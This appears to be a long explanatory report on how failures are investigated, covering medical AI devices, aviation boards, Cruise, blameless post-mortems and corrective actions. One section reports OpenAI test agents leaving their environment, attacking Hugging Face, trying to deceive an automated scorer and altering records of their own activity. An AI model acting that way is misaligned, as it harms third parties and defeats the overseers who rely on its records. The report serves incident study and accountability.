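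Next, the manufacturer decides whether it must report the event to the FDA. It does not have to report if someone qualified to make a medical judgement reasonably concludes that the device did not cause or contribute to the injury. Prediction models complicate this judgement because they are expected to miss some patients. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues found that a widely used commercial sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis at a Michigan hospital. A manufacturer could argue that a model designed to catch 80% of cases has not malfunctioned when it misses one, but the duty to report a serious injury does not depend on a malfunction.

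A single missed patient can't show whether the model is performing worse than it should, so reviewers need to look at a series of cases. Suppose 40 of the hospital's patients developed sepsis in the five weeks after the laboratory's change. A model that catches 80% should miss about eight of them. If it missed 17, chance is a poor explanation, because a model working as designed would miss at least that many only about once in 1,000 such periods. The manufacturer can't do this calculation alone, since only the hospital knows which patients had sepsis.

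The software team follows the IEC 62304 steps outlined in the first section. It files a problem report stating the type of problem, its scope and how critical it is, and must either request a change or record why none is needed. In the invented case, the engineers replay the saved inputs, get 19% again and see that the model handled a missing value exactly as the specification required. They could close the report at that point, even though the specification itself is the problem because it lets an important input disappear without anyone noticing.

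ISO 13485 distinguishes between repairing a problem and preventing it from happening again, and manufacturers often call the preventive work CAPA (corrective and preventive action). Updating the software to recognise the new laboratory code is a repair. A corrective action would make the software warn the hospital whenever an input it normally receives stops arriving. A preventive action deals with a problem that has not happened yet, such as a result arriving in different units. The manufacturer must also check that a corrective action works and doesn't create new dangers.

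The manufacturer also needs to update the risk file required by ISO 14971. Suppose it assumed in the file that the model misses 20 of every 100 patients with sepsis and that nurses notice 90% of those in their ordinary checks, which leaves two patients with late treatment. If the hospital's interviews show that nurses trust the green label and notice only 60%, the number rises to eight. The risk would be four times the figure in the file, even though the model's accuracy had not changed. The manufacturer might then have to change the label even if it doesn't change the model.

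The last decision is whether to recall the product. Because a correction can count as a recall, a manufacturer that adds a missing-lactate warning to its next routine release may be carrying out a recall without telling the FDA. To make the decision properly, the manufacturer has to estimate the danger at all 60 hospitals, including those that have reported nothing.

### Where the two reviews fail to meet

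By day 18 the hospital and the manufacturer had each found half of the explanation. The hospital had a lactate result in the patient's record and knew that the laboratory had changed a code, but it could not see what the model had received. The manufacturer's log showed an empty field, and its engineers assumed that nobody had ordered the test. If they had never compared records, the hospital might have reported that the model was inaccurate, and the manufacturer might have reported that it had worked as designed.

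The rules encourage such a comparison but don't guarantee it. Under ISO 13485, if a manufacturer's investigation shows that someone outside the company contributed to a complaint, the two must exchange the relevant information. That helps only after the manufacturer suspects the hospital's laboratory. Under American reporting rules, a manufacturer should also make a reasonable effort to get missing facts from the hospital. Hospital staff sometimes refuse because of patient privacy, but the main American health privacy law permits them to give a manufacturer information about the safety of its device.

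Finding out whether the same thing has happened elsewhere is harder. The hospital sees only its own patients. The manufacturer could look across all 60 hospitals, but only if they send it data and it knows what to look for. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites research on a risk model that the Veterans Health Administration used across its national network. Over time, false positives increased and a smaller share of the patients it flagged were truly at high risk. Researchers could detect the change because one organisation ran the hospitals and held the records. Most hospitals that share a commercial product have no such arrangement.

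In the invented case, 38% of patients had a lactate value in the model's inputs before the laboratory's change, and none did afterwards. If each hospital had sent the manufacturer just that percentage every day, with no information about individual patients, the manufacturer could have noticed the drop and called the hospital within a day or two. Sebin and Karaman Sebin include missing data among the measures they recommend monitoring, and they propose that the developer and a clinician responsible for the system investigate any unexplained shift.

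### A proposed AI incident report

Sebin and Karaman Sebin also propose a standard list of items for reports of AI incidents in health care. The table applies their list to the sepsis alert and adds who could supply each item.

| Item | In the invented case | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Sepsis alert, version 4.2 | Manufacturer |
| Intended use | Hourly warning for adults on general wards | Manufacturer |
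| Clinical setting | A medical ward at night, with one nurse for eight patients | Hospital |
| State of the input | Lactate missing, and a healthy value in its place | Both |
| Output and uncertainty | 19%, no alert, no measure of uncertainty | Manufacturer |
| User's response | The nurse saw "low risk" and moved on | Hospital |
| What happened next in the patient's care | Treatment started six hours late | Hospital |
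| Severity | Permanent kidney failure | Hospital |
| Affected subgroup | No difference found by age, sex or ethnic group | Both |
| Corrective action | New code added, and a warning for missing inputs | Both |
| Recurrence | The same problem at three other hospitals | Manufacturer |
| Number of people exposed, if it can be defined | 1,600 patients scored since the laboratory's change | Both |

Most adverse event reports lack the last item, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The version also matters, because two hospitals with the same product may be using different software. In a 2026 analysis cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates.

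The list separates the AI's output, the user's response and the effect on the patient, which can differ greatly. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a review of a language model that advised clinicians at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. They also judged that an existing risk had been fully mitigated in 118 consultations. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious harm to the model. Counting only harmful outputs would therefore make the system look much worse than counting only injured patients.

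The proposal has no item for local settings, such as the 20% threshold, or for recent changes to connected systems. A report could therefore state that lactate was missing without mentioning the laboratory's new code. The list is also long for a nurse at the end of a night shift, and complicated forms discouraged reporting in the British maternity study described earlier. The software could fill in the version, inputs and output and leave the nurse to describe what she saw and did. Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that nobody has tested their wider scheme in practice, and that they chose the supporting studies without a systematic search.

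Hospitals also need somewhere to send such reports. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health care and technology organisations, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after installing them and report safety events confidentially through channels such as patient safety organisations. Confidentiality might encourage hospitals to report, but these channels have the same drawback as other confidential reporting.

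### Who is responsible for generative AI devices

The division of responsibility may become harder to settle with generative AI, which produces text or other new content. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. The invented sepsis alert would fall outside that definition because it calculates a percentage, but a later version that used a language model to read the nurses' notes and write advice would probably fall within it. MedTech Dive reported after the paper came out that no medical device on the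 market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA suggests judging the risk of such a device on two scales: what the software does, from giving information to acting entirely on its own, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. "Risk of sepsis: 19%" would be lower on the first scale than "No antibiotics needed", even if both came from the same calculation.

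The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the kinds of monitoring under consideration as repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of a sample of outputs, and checks for declining performance. She notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade and might need new legal powers to do so. If it did, investigators would have to find more of the dangerous faults after failures. The kind of monitoring would also matter, because a benchmark test at the manufacturer's office would not have found the missing lactate values, as the test data would have used the old code. Clinicians who compared a sample of scores with patients' records might have found them.

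Many of these products will be built on a model from a third company, which will also hold some of the evidence. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, whoever supplied the model. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect changes to that model, for example through contracts or technical controls. Model suppliers could also choose to file information with the FDA for device makers to cite in their applications. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that device makers often know little about how a supplier designed or trained its model, which can make it hard to attribute an error to the device itself.

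RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments on the paper, which offered competing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the companies that make the tools to be responsible for their safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) had already urged the FDA to set standards for how vendors and developers measure the performance of AI devices after hospitals start using them.

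Industry puts more emphasis on the clinician's role. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to make patient safety, clinician oversight and practical feasibility central to its rules, and warns that badly calibrated rules could discourage investment. The Chamber represents health systems as well as device makers, so its view is not only that of manufacturers. But makers have a commercial reason to favour clinician oversight, because a supervised product would count as less risky on the FDA's scale than one that acts alone. After an incident, some also attribute problems to the user, as Medtronic did when it told the FDA that "user confusion" explained some reports about its heart monitors.

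The hospitals' argument is strong for anything that depends on the model's design, which a small hospital lacks the data and staff to evaluate. It is weaker for what happens on the ward, since no manufacturer could know that a laboratory had changed a code unless someone told it. The argument for clinician oversight is weak where an alert never appears, because a nurse can question only advice that she sees and has time to check. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a similar problem with products for patients, asking whether telling users to talk to their doctor makes a product's advice less directive.

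Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide the work according to what each side can control. Developers are responsible for the model's data, versions and known limits. Hospitals test the model locally, design the work around it, monitor it and respond to incidents, and clinicians need the time and authority to overrule it. This division does not make clear who should tell the manufacturer about a new laboratory code. The hospital and the manufacturer could settle that in their contract by listing the changes each must announce to the other and naming a person on each side to receive these notices. The same two people could exchange records on the first day of an investigation instead of the thirty-sixth.

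## Who investigates in aviation, road transport and technology companies

In the sepsis example, the hospital and the manufacturer each investigated an event that could cost them money and damage their reputations. In aviation, governments try to avoid this conflict of interest by having a separate board investigate accidents. Such boards investigate only a few road accidents, and technology companies mostly investigate themselves or choose the investigator. These arrangements differ in how independent the investigators are, whether they can compel anyone to hand over evidence, how they treat witnesses, how long they take, and who can read the result.

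### International rules for aircraft accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigation in Annex 13 to its founding convention. The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer or airline. After the Lion Air 737 MAX crash, for example, Indonesia's accident investigation board led the investigation, and its American counterpart, the NTSB, represented the United States, with Boeing's engineers as advisers.

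The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator's decisions may have contributed to the accident. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. It also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation. A court can obtain them only if the competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it may do to future investigations. Countries don't always apply these rules the same way in their own laws. In France, a criminal inquiry usually runs alongside the safety investigation.

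### The American board

The NTSB has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975. The president nominates its five members for fixed terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one political party. Despite these protections, President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended, and Brown sued.

The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, and can take wreckage and test it. It cannot fine anyone or force a company to adopt its recommendations. American law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, but the agency usually publishes interview transcripts and cannot promise a witness immunity from prosecution. The operator in Uber's Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, although prosecutors had decided not to charge the company.

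The US National Transportation Safety Board took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash. The board publishes the factual evidence in a public file and votes on the findings at a public meeting. It investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States in some form but only a few road crashes. It leaves most road crashes to the police and, when a crash suggests a defect, to the road safety regulator. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for special inspectors who will investigate incidents with self-driving vehicles without assigning blame.

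### Manufacturers as parties

The NTSB has only a few hundred staff and cannot know every aircraft and computer system in detail. It therefore invites organisations whose products, employees or activities were involved to join the investigation as "parties". After an airline crash, these usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party.

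Engineers from the parties work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator and covering a subject such as engines or flight controls. They help collect the facts and can check the group's factual report for mistakes. The NTSB's staff then write the analysis without them. Each party may submit its own view of the cause, which the NTSB publishes.

A manufacturer's engineers can read its data formats, run its test equipment and start fixing a hazard before the investigation ends. The parties to an investigation also have opposing interests, so an airline may notice if a manufacturer plays down a defect. But a party learns early about evidence that may later be used against it in court, and has a reason to direct attention away from itself. In a study of the NTSB around 2000, the research organisation RAND warned about this conflict of interest and recommended that the board use independent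 experts more.

The investigation of USAir flight 427 shows both the benefit of involving the manufacturer and the conflict of interest this creates. The Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board. Two years later, a Boeing engineer noticed in test data that a jammed valve could make the rudder move the opposite way from the pilot's command. Boeing still argued that the evidence did not establish a rudder malfunction, and suggested that the pilots had caused the crash. The NTSB had relied on Boeing's knowledge to find the fault, but it had the authority to reject Boeing's explanation, and in 1999 it concluded that the rudder had most likely reversed.

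Parties to an NTSB investigation agree not to publicise it without permission. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party after the company released information about a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after an executive gave reporters unreleased details about a panel that had blown out of a 737 in flight. These penalties can also hinder the investigation, because investigators may still need the company's help. This problem would be worse with an AI model that only its developer can run.

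### The air traffic stoppage of November 2026

Aviation boards mainly investigate accidents to aircraft. When a failure stops thousands of flights without damaging a plane, the investigation may be left to the organisations that ran the system. This happened in the United States after a stoppage on 13 November 2026. Officials found no AI involvement, but the cause is disputed, and no independent party took part in the investigation.

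At about 3:30 that afternoon, the network that carries radio and radar data to air traffic controllers became unstable. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network for the FAA, had been replacing equipment at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The instability affected 17 of the FAA's 22 main regional control centres. The FAA halted departures nationwide, but aircraft already in the air continued to land safely. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stoppage.

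Some people suspected AI because the FAA had extended a new planning tool, SMART, nationwide three days earlier. SMART recommends changes to flight routes, and people decide whether to follow them. AP's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reported that government officials and the tool's designer denied any connection. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, later suggested "superintelligence" as a cause of that week's outages. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*, reported that the FAA blamed its equipment instead and switched off its new routers the next day.

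By early December, the organisations involved had given five explanations.

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| L3Harris, the contractor | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse |
| Cisco, maker of the older routers | L3Harris enabled a broadcasting feature in an unsuitable part of the network and was slow to detect the trouble |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), owner of Juniper, which made the new device | The device did exactly what L3Harris had configured it to do |
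| Sean Duffy, transportation secretary | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and monitored the network inadequately |
| Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA | A bad installation and configuration exposed a design flaw that nobody had noticed |

Cisco's account comes from its own post-mortem. The Wall Street Journal saw the post-mortem and described it in a story that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reported HPE's position, including its claim that the device was not a router.

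These accounts disagree more about responsibility than about events. All five are consistent with a flood of messages that began when L3Harris connected new equipment to old. Calling the equipment "incompatible" attributes the problem to the products, whereas calling it "wrongly configured" attributes it to a mistake by the contractor. Duffy and Cisco both said the two makers' products can work together if someone integrates them properly. WPXI (2026) noted that L3Harris did not explain why this device caused trouble when 68 others of the same model were already running.

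The other 68 devices may never have encountered the combination of conditions that Bedford described to Congress. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, he said the technician had first tried to install the router on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre line interfered with the configuration, and the resulting traffic on a backup line overwhelmed parts of the network. Investigators could test this explanation by connecting the same equipment in a laboratory and changing one condition at a time. FAA staff did examine the equipment, but in a laboratory that belonged to L3Harris.

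The FAA also depended on L3Harris for records. On 2 December Duffy told senators, "I can't get the logs because they own it," according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The FAA had not been able to interview the technician either. L3Harris replied that it had given full access and that officials had begun reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Both statements could be true if officials could read the logs there but not take copies. That would still be a poor arrangement, because investigators need their own copy to analyse the logs themselves and check that nothing has changed.

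Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's oversight of it. An inspector general works inside the department but has some legal protection from its leaders, and can subpoena documents. The request adds independence, but it also shifts the purpose toward investigating possible fraud. Duffy's memo, quoted in ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), raised "potential misrepresentations" about testing, installation and monitoring, and he also asked whether the company had submitted false claims. Technicians who might become witnesses in a fraud case have good reason to say little. The inspector general had not published any findings by early December.

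The FAA's role deserves as much attention as the contractor's. Duffy admitted that the agency's oversight had fallen short. In 2009 a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor caused a similar failure, and an FAA report found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had not worked. Seventeen years later, L3Harris took several hours to locate the source of the outage, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026). An independent investigator would want to know what the FAA did about the earlier finding.

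### Cruise and the review it commissioned

A company under suspicion can hire outsiders to investigate it. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did this after an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

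Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting regulators. They planned to let officials see what had happened by playing the full video. But poor internet connections interfered with the video in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's initial written report to the federal road safety regulator also omitted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the part of the video up to the first stop and heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

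Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents. An engineering firm, Exponent, studied the vehicle and found that it had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise published the results in January 2024, less than four months after the accident. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had tried to mislead officials.

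In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and made a more serious admission to federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The lawyers' review was quick, detailed and unflattering, and Cruise had no obligation to publish it. But it was too mild on the question that mattered most to regulators, whether the company had been honest with them. A law firm also owes its duties to the client that hired it, so employees who speak to it can't assume that it will protect their interests, and the client may give their statements to prosecutors.

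### The blameless post-mortem

The people who run software investigate most of its failures themselves, without a board or a law firm, often using a method from web operations. By around 2010, some websites were changing their software many times a day, and engineers had to learn from frequent small outages. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described the company's "blameless" post-mortems in a 2012 essay. He drew on the work of Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents in aviation and medicine. Google described its own version in a 2016 book about running large online services.

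An engineer who took part in the response usually writes the first draft of the post-mortem within a few days. Google's template starts with a summary, the effect on users, the trigger and the causes. It then covers how the team detected and resolved the failure, what went well, what went badly and where the team was lucky, followed by a timeline. Each corrective action has a named owner. Colleagues review the draft, and the company shares it widely so that other teams can learn from it.

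Allspaw asked engineers to describe in detail what they did, saw, expected and assumed at the time. Often nobody else knows these things. An engineer who expects to lose her job may leave out the command she typed by mistake, and then the company will never learn that the screen made two servers look alike. Punishing her might make her colleagues more careful, but it also teaches them to hide mistakes.

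Aviation has used the same reasoning for much longer. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Some evidence also comes from medicine, where Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital units found more recorded drug errors in units with better leadership and teamwork. She thought nurses there were more willing to report errors. The sample was small, and the study could not rule out other differences between the units.

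The main objection to blameless post-mortems is that they can protect managers more than engineers. Suppose a director is told that an insulin pump's tests do not cover what happens when a sensor reconnects, and ships the pump anyway to meet a deadline. If "blameless" means that nobody may mention individual decisions, the report will describe inadequate test coverage but omit the warning and the deadline, and the next product may have the same problem. The report may also embarrass the managers who decide whether to share it.

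A report can avoid blame without leaving out decisions, though this objection is right about how companies can misuse the method. The report can identify people by role, state that the director received the warning on 3 March and approved the release on 5 March, and explain what the director knew and what pressure the company was under. Recklessness and dishonesty still belong in a separate process, as they do in hospitals, and no company can promise its staff that a regulator or prosecutor will not get involved.

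### How OpenAI's July 2026 incident was investigated

AI developers have begun to combine internal post-mortems with outside reviews. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

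On 29 July, Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem of the rogue AI attack against it. OpenAI published its own on 26 August, 37 days after the attack was discovered, together with a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compared the documents. OpenAI's 37-page report covered events before, during and after the attack, and the company acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

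OpenAI arranged for the outside researchers, from METR and Redwood, to talk to its staff and gave them datasets that included about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning. In their 91-page analysis, they concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. This replaced the earlier accepted explanation, that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to a test. A correction that only guarded the answers more closely would not remove the motive to deceive the scorer.

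The conclusion relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced a model. Some agents had also tried to alter records of their own activity. The researchers had many transcripts to compare, so the finding does not depend on one agent's account. Replaying the situation with one condition changed would still be a stronger test.

OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. The activities that led to the attack had begun in May, and OpenAI did not identify its agents as the source until 20 July. The outside researchers could therefore study the agents' actions in the most important week, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why its staff and monitoring systems missed the earlier signs. A CAST analysis, which examines every controller in a system, would also cover OpenAI's managers, whom only the company itself examined.

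Forlini also criticised OpenAI's report for what it left out. It did not include the instructions that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, and OpenAI did not answer her question about them. The report also contained no code and less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. Some details could help an attacker, so a company may have good reasons not to publish them, but it has less reason to withhold them from outside investigators who have agreed to keep them confidential.

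### Proposals for independent AI investigations

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed that AI companies log all incidents in which agents seriously violate people's intentions and investigate the worst in depth (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them thoroughly. METR had documented 44 incidents across several companies in a May 2026 report, so the proposal was not only a response to one unusual attack.

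METR asks for several kinds of access, each of which answers a different question:

- Investigators who can run the models involved can test when the behaviour recurs, and whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances.
- Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked, let them reconstruct the incident without relying on the company's selection.
- Interviews with staff can explain what people knew and which safeguards they thought were active.
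- Automated searches of the training data can show how often similar behaviour occurred in training, and whether training rewarded it.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This resembles removing a component and replaying a failure. Retraining a large model could be very expensive, so investigators might have to use a smaller one, and the results might not apply to the original. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry.

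The access METR reports receiving from OpenAI covered some of this list. METR thanked the company for transcripts and conversations with staff, and called the arrangement an excellent precedent. But a company that grants access voluntarily can refuse it next time, perhaps when the likely findings are worse. METR also works with several large AI developers and needs their cooperation for its other research. The same dependence would worry people in an airline safety board, though it is not evidence that METR softened its findings.

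A public board with legal powers would solve part of this problem. In a 2017 lecture, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. Such a board could subpoena logs, set its own scope and publish without a company's permission. It would still need people who understand the newest models, many of whom work for the developers, so it would probably have to include developers as parties to its investigations. The NTSB's experience suggests that the developer's engineers should help to collect and explain the evidence but have no part in writing the conclusions, and that the board should have its own experts who can repeat the important tests.

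The table compares the three main arrangements. The reviews for Cruise and OpenAI belong in the middle column, although OpenAI's outside researchers worked alongside an internal investigation.

| | Independent board | Review commissioned by the company | Internal blameless post-mortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate from the company and the regulator, but relies on both for expertise | Outsiders do the work, but the company chooses them and sets the scope | Colleagues investigate; a leader from another department helps |
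| Power to compel evidence | Subpoenas, in the NTSB's case | Only what the company agrees to provide | Managers can instruct staff but not suppliers |
| Protection of witnesses | The board does not punish; prosecutors and employers still can | Depends on the company, which may share statements with authorities | The employer promises not to punish honest mistakes; courts are not bound by this |
| Speed | Preliminary facts in about a month; often one to two years for the full report | 37 days for OpenAI; under four months for Cruise | Usually days or weeks |
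| Publication | Normally public, with the supporting evidence | The company decides | Usually stays inside the company |

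## Choosing corrective actions and testing that they work

Even the NTSB can only recommend changes. The company or hospital that runs the system decides what to change and then has to find out whether the change worked. Both steps often go wrong because the easiest corrections tend to be the least effective.

### How health care ranks corrective actions

American hospitals often rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The Department of Veterans Affairs adapted the ranking in 2001 from one that other industries had long used to protect workers. It appears in *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, the hospital guidance described earlier, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) now distributes.

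Strong actions require people to remember little or nothing, such as a tube connector that fits only the right socket. Medium actions ("intermediate" in RCA2) make the right step easier, for example with a checklist or a standard patient handover. Weak actions, such as training, warnings and new policies, rely on people to behave differently while everything else stays the same.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to recommend insulin doses. The model recommends 24 units for a woman with severe kidney failure, who needs about 8 because her body clears insulin slowly. The model's training data included few patients like her. A nurse accepts the recommendation, and the patient's glucose falls dangerously low.

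| Strength | Corrective action | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Separate software blocks any dose above a limit that depends on weight and kidney function | The kidney result is wrong or missing |
| Medium | The nurse completes an on-screen checklist, which includes kidney function, before confirming a dose | A busy nurse ticks every box without looking |
| Weak | The hospital emails nurses a reminder that the model can overdose patients with kidney failure | A temporary nurse never receives the email |

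A software change can be a strong corrective action or a fairly weak one. RCA2 puts software changes in the middle group and gives the example of drug interaction alerts, which a doctor can dismiss. But IHI's *Action Hierarchy Tool* lists a software change as a strong action. In its example, a patient's abnormal chest X-ray got no follow-up, and she came back a year later with advanced lung cancer. The strong action is for the system to add such results to the discharge papers automatically and require the next doctor to acknowledge them. A useful test is to ask what happens if the user ignores the new feature.

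Weak actions are still useful, since nurses need to know why the software has blocked a dose. RCA2 calls for at least one strong or medium action from each review, and the Joint Commission's *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* calls for one for each root cause. However, the ranking is based only on how an action works, so an action can rank as strong even if it addresses the wrong cause and won't prevent the failure from recurring.

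### What 300 Australian investigations recommended

Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined how often hospitals follow this advice. They asked New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland for all their investigations of the most harmful incidents from 2022 and 2023. They then randomly sampled 100 reports per state, reflecting the mix of incidents and investigation types. The 300 reports came from 56 health services. Some reports were unavailable, including legally protected ones in Queensland and those of high public interest in Victoria.

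The researchers assigned each contributing factor to one or more of six levels: people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, internal environment and external environment. They rated the recommendations using a version of the Veterans Affairs ranking. A factor or recommendation could fall into several categories, so the first six rows below count classifications, while the last four count investigations.

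| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Factors at the level of people | 677 of 1,458 | 46% (47% in the paper) |
| Factors at the level of tools and technology | 333 of 1,458 | 23% |
| Factors in the external environment, such as government budgets | 34 of 1,458 | 2% |
| Medium recommendations | 665 of 1,314 | 51% |
| Weak recommendations | 560 of 1,314 | 43% |
| Strong recommendations | 82 of 1,314 | 6% |
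| Investigations that named no contributing factor | 70 of 300 | 23% |
| Investigations that named only factors at the level of people | 32 of 300 | 11% |
| Investigations that made no recommendation | 42 of 300 | 14% |
| Investigations that made at least one strong recommendation | 61 of 300 | 20% |

Investigators claimed to take a systems approach in almost every report, but they used AcciMap in only four of the 300. Nearly half the findings were at the level of people, which includes communication within teams and the patient's own condition, so not all of them blamed staff. Even so, investigators rarely looked far beyond the ward.

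The share of medium recommendations may be too high. It includes 250 proposals to review or improve an existing policy, whereas RCA2 classes a new policy as a weak action. Counting those 250 as weak would raise the weak share from 43% to 62%.

One researcher coded each report, and the coding involved judgement. The team met weekly to settle unclear cases, but the published tests of agreement between researchers cover only the type of incident. Only eight of the 300 incidents mainly concerned medical devices or equipment, so investigations of software could look different. Bowditch and colleagues recorded what investigators recommended, but did not measure whether hospitals acted on it or whether patients became safer.

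The study is evidence that human review does not guarantee a good investigation. Bowditch and colleagues recommend trained, independent investigators who watch staff at work as well as interviewing them and reading documents. They cite research on aviation incidents in which human factors specialists identified 15 or 16 contributing factors per investigation, compared with an average of 3.1 in the Australian reports. That average is low for events that killed or seriously harmed patients, although a longer list is not always better.

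Hospitals also find weak actions easier to finish. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* followed 148 corrective actions at an American teaching hospital. Staff completed 98% of the weak actions and 81% of the medium ones. A hospital that judges its safety work by the share of actions completed therefore gives investigators a reason to recommend more weak actions, such as reminders.

### Requiring a person to approve AI-written code

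After a failure in AI-written code, managers often require a person to approve every such change, as Amazon reportedly did after its outages, though the company denied it. Such approval resembles a double check, in which one person calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation. RCA2 rates double checks as a weak safeguard and rates having two nurses calculate the dose independently as medium.

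The same distinction could improve code review. A reviewer who reads finished code can easily follow its logic and make the same mistake. A mismatch is easier to see if the reviewer first writes down what the code should do, using only the requirement. For the insulin pump from the first section, the reviewer might write "reject any reading more than 15 minutes old, including after a reconnection" and then check whether the code does that.

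Approval also takes time that reviewers may not have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed changes per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. By April 2026 the total number of changes was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

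The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while approving twice as many without comment, though a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

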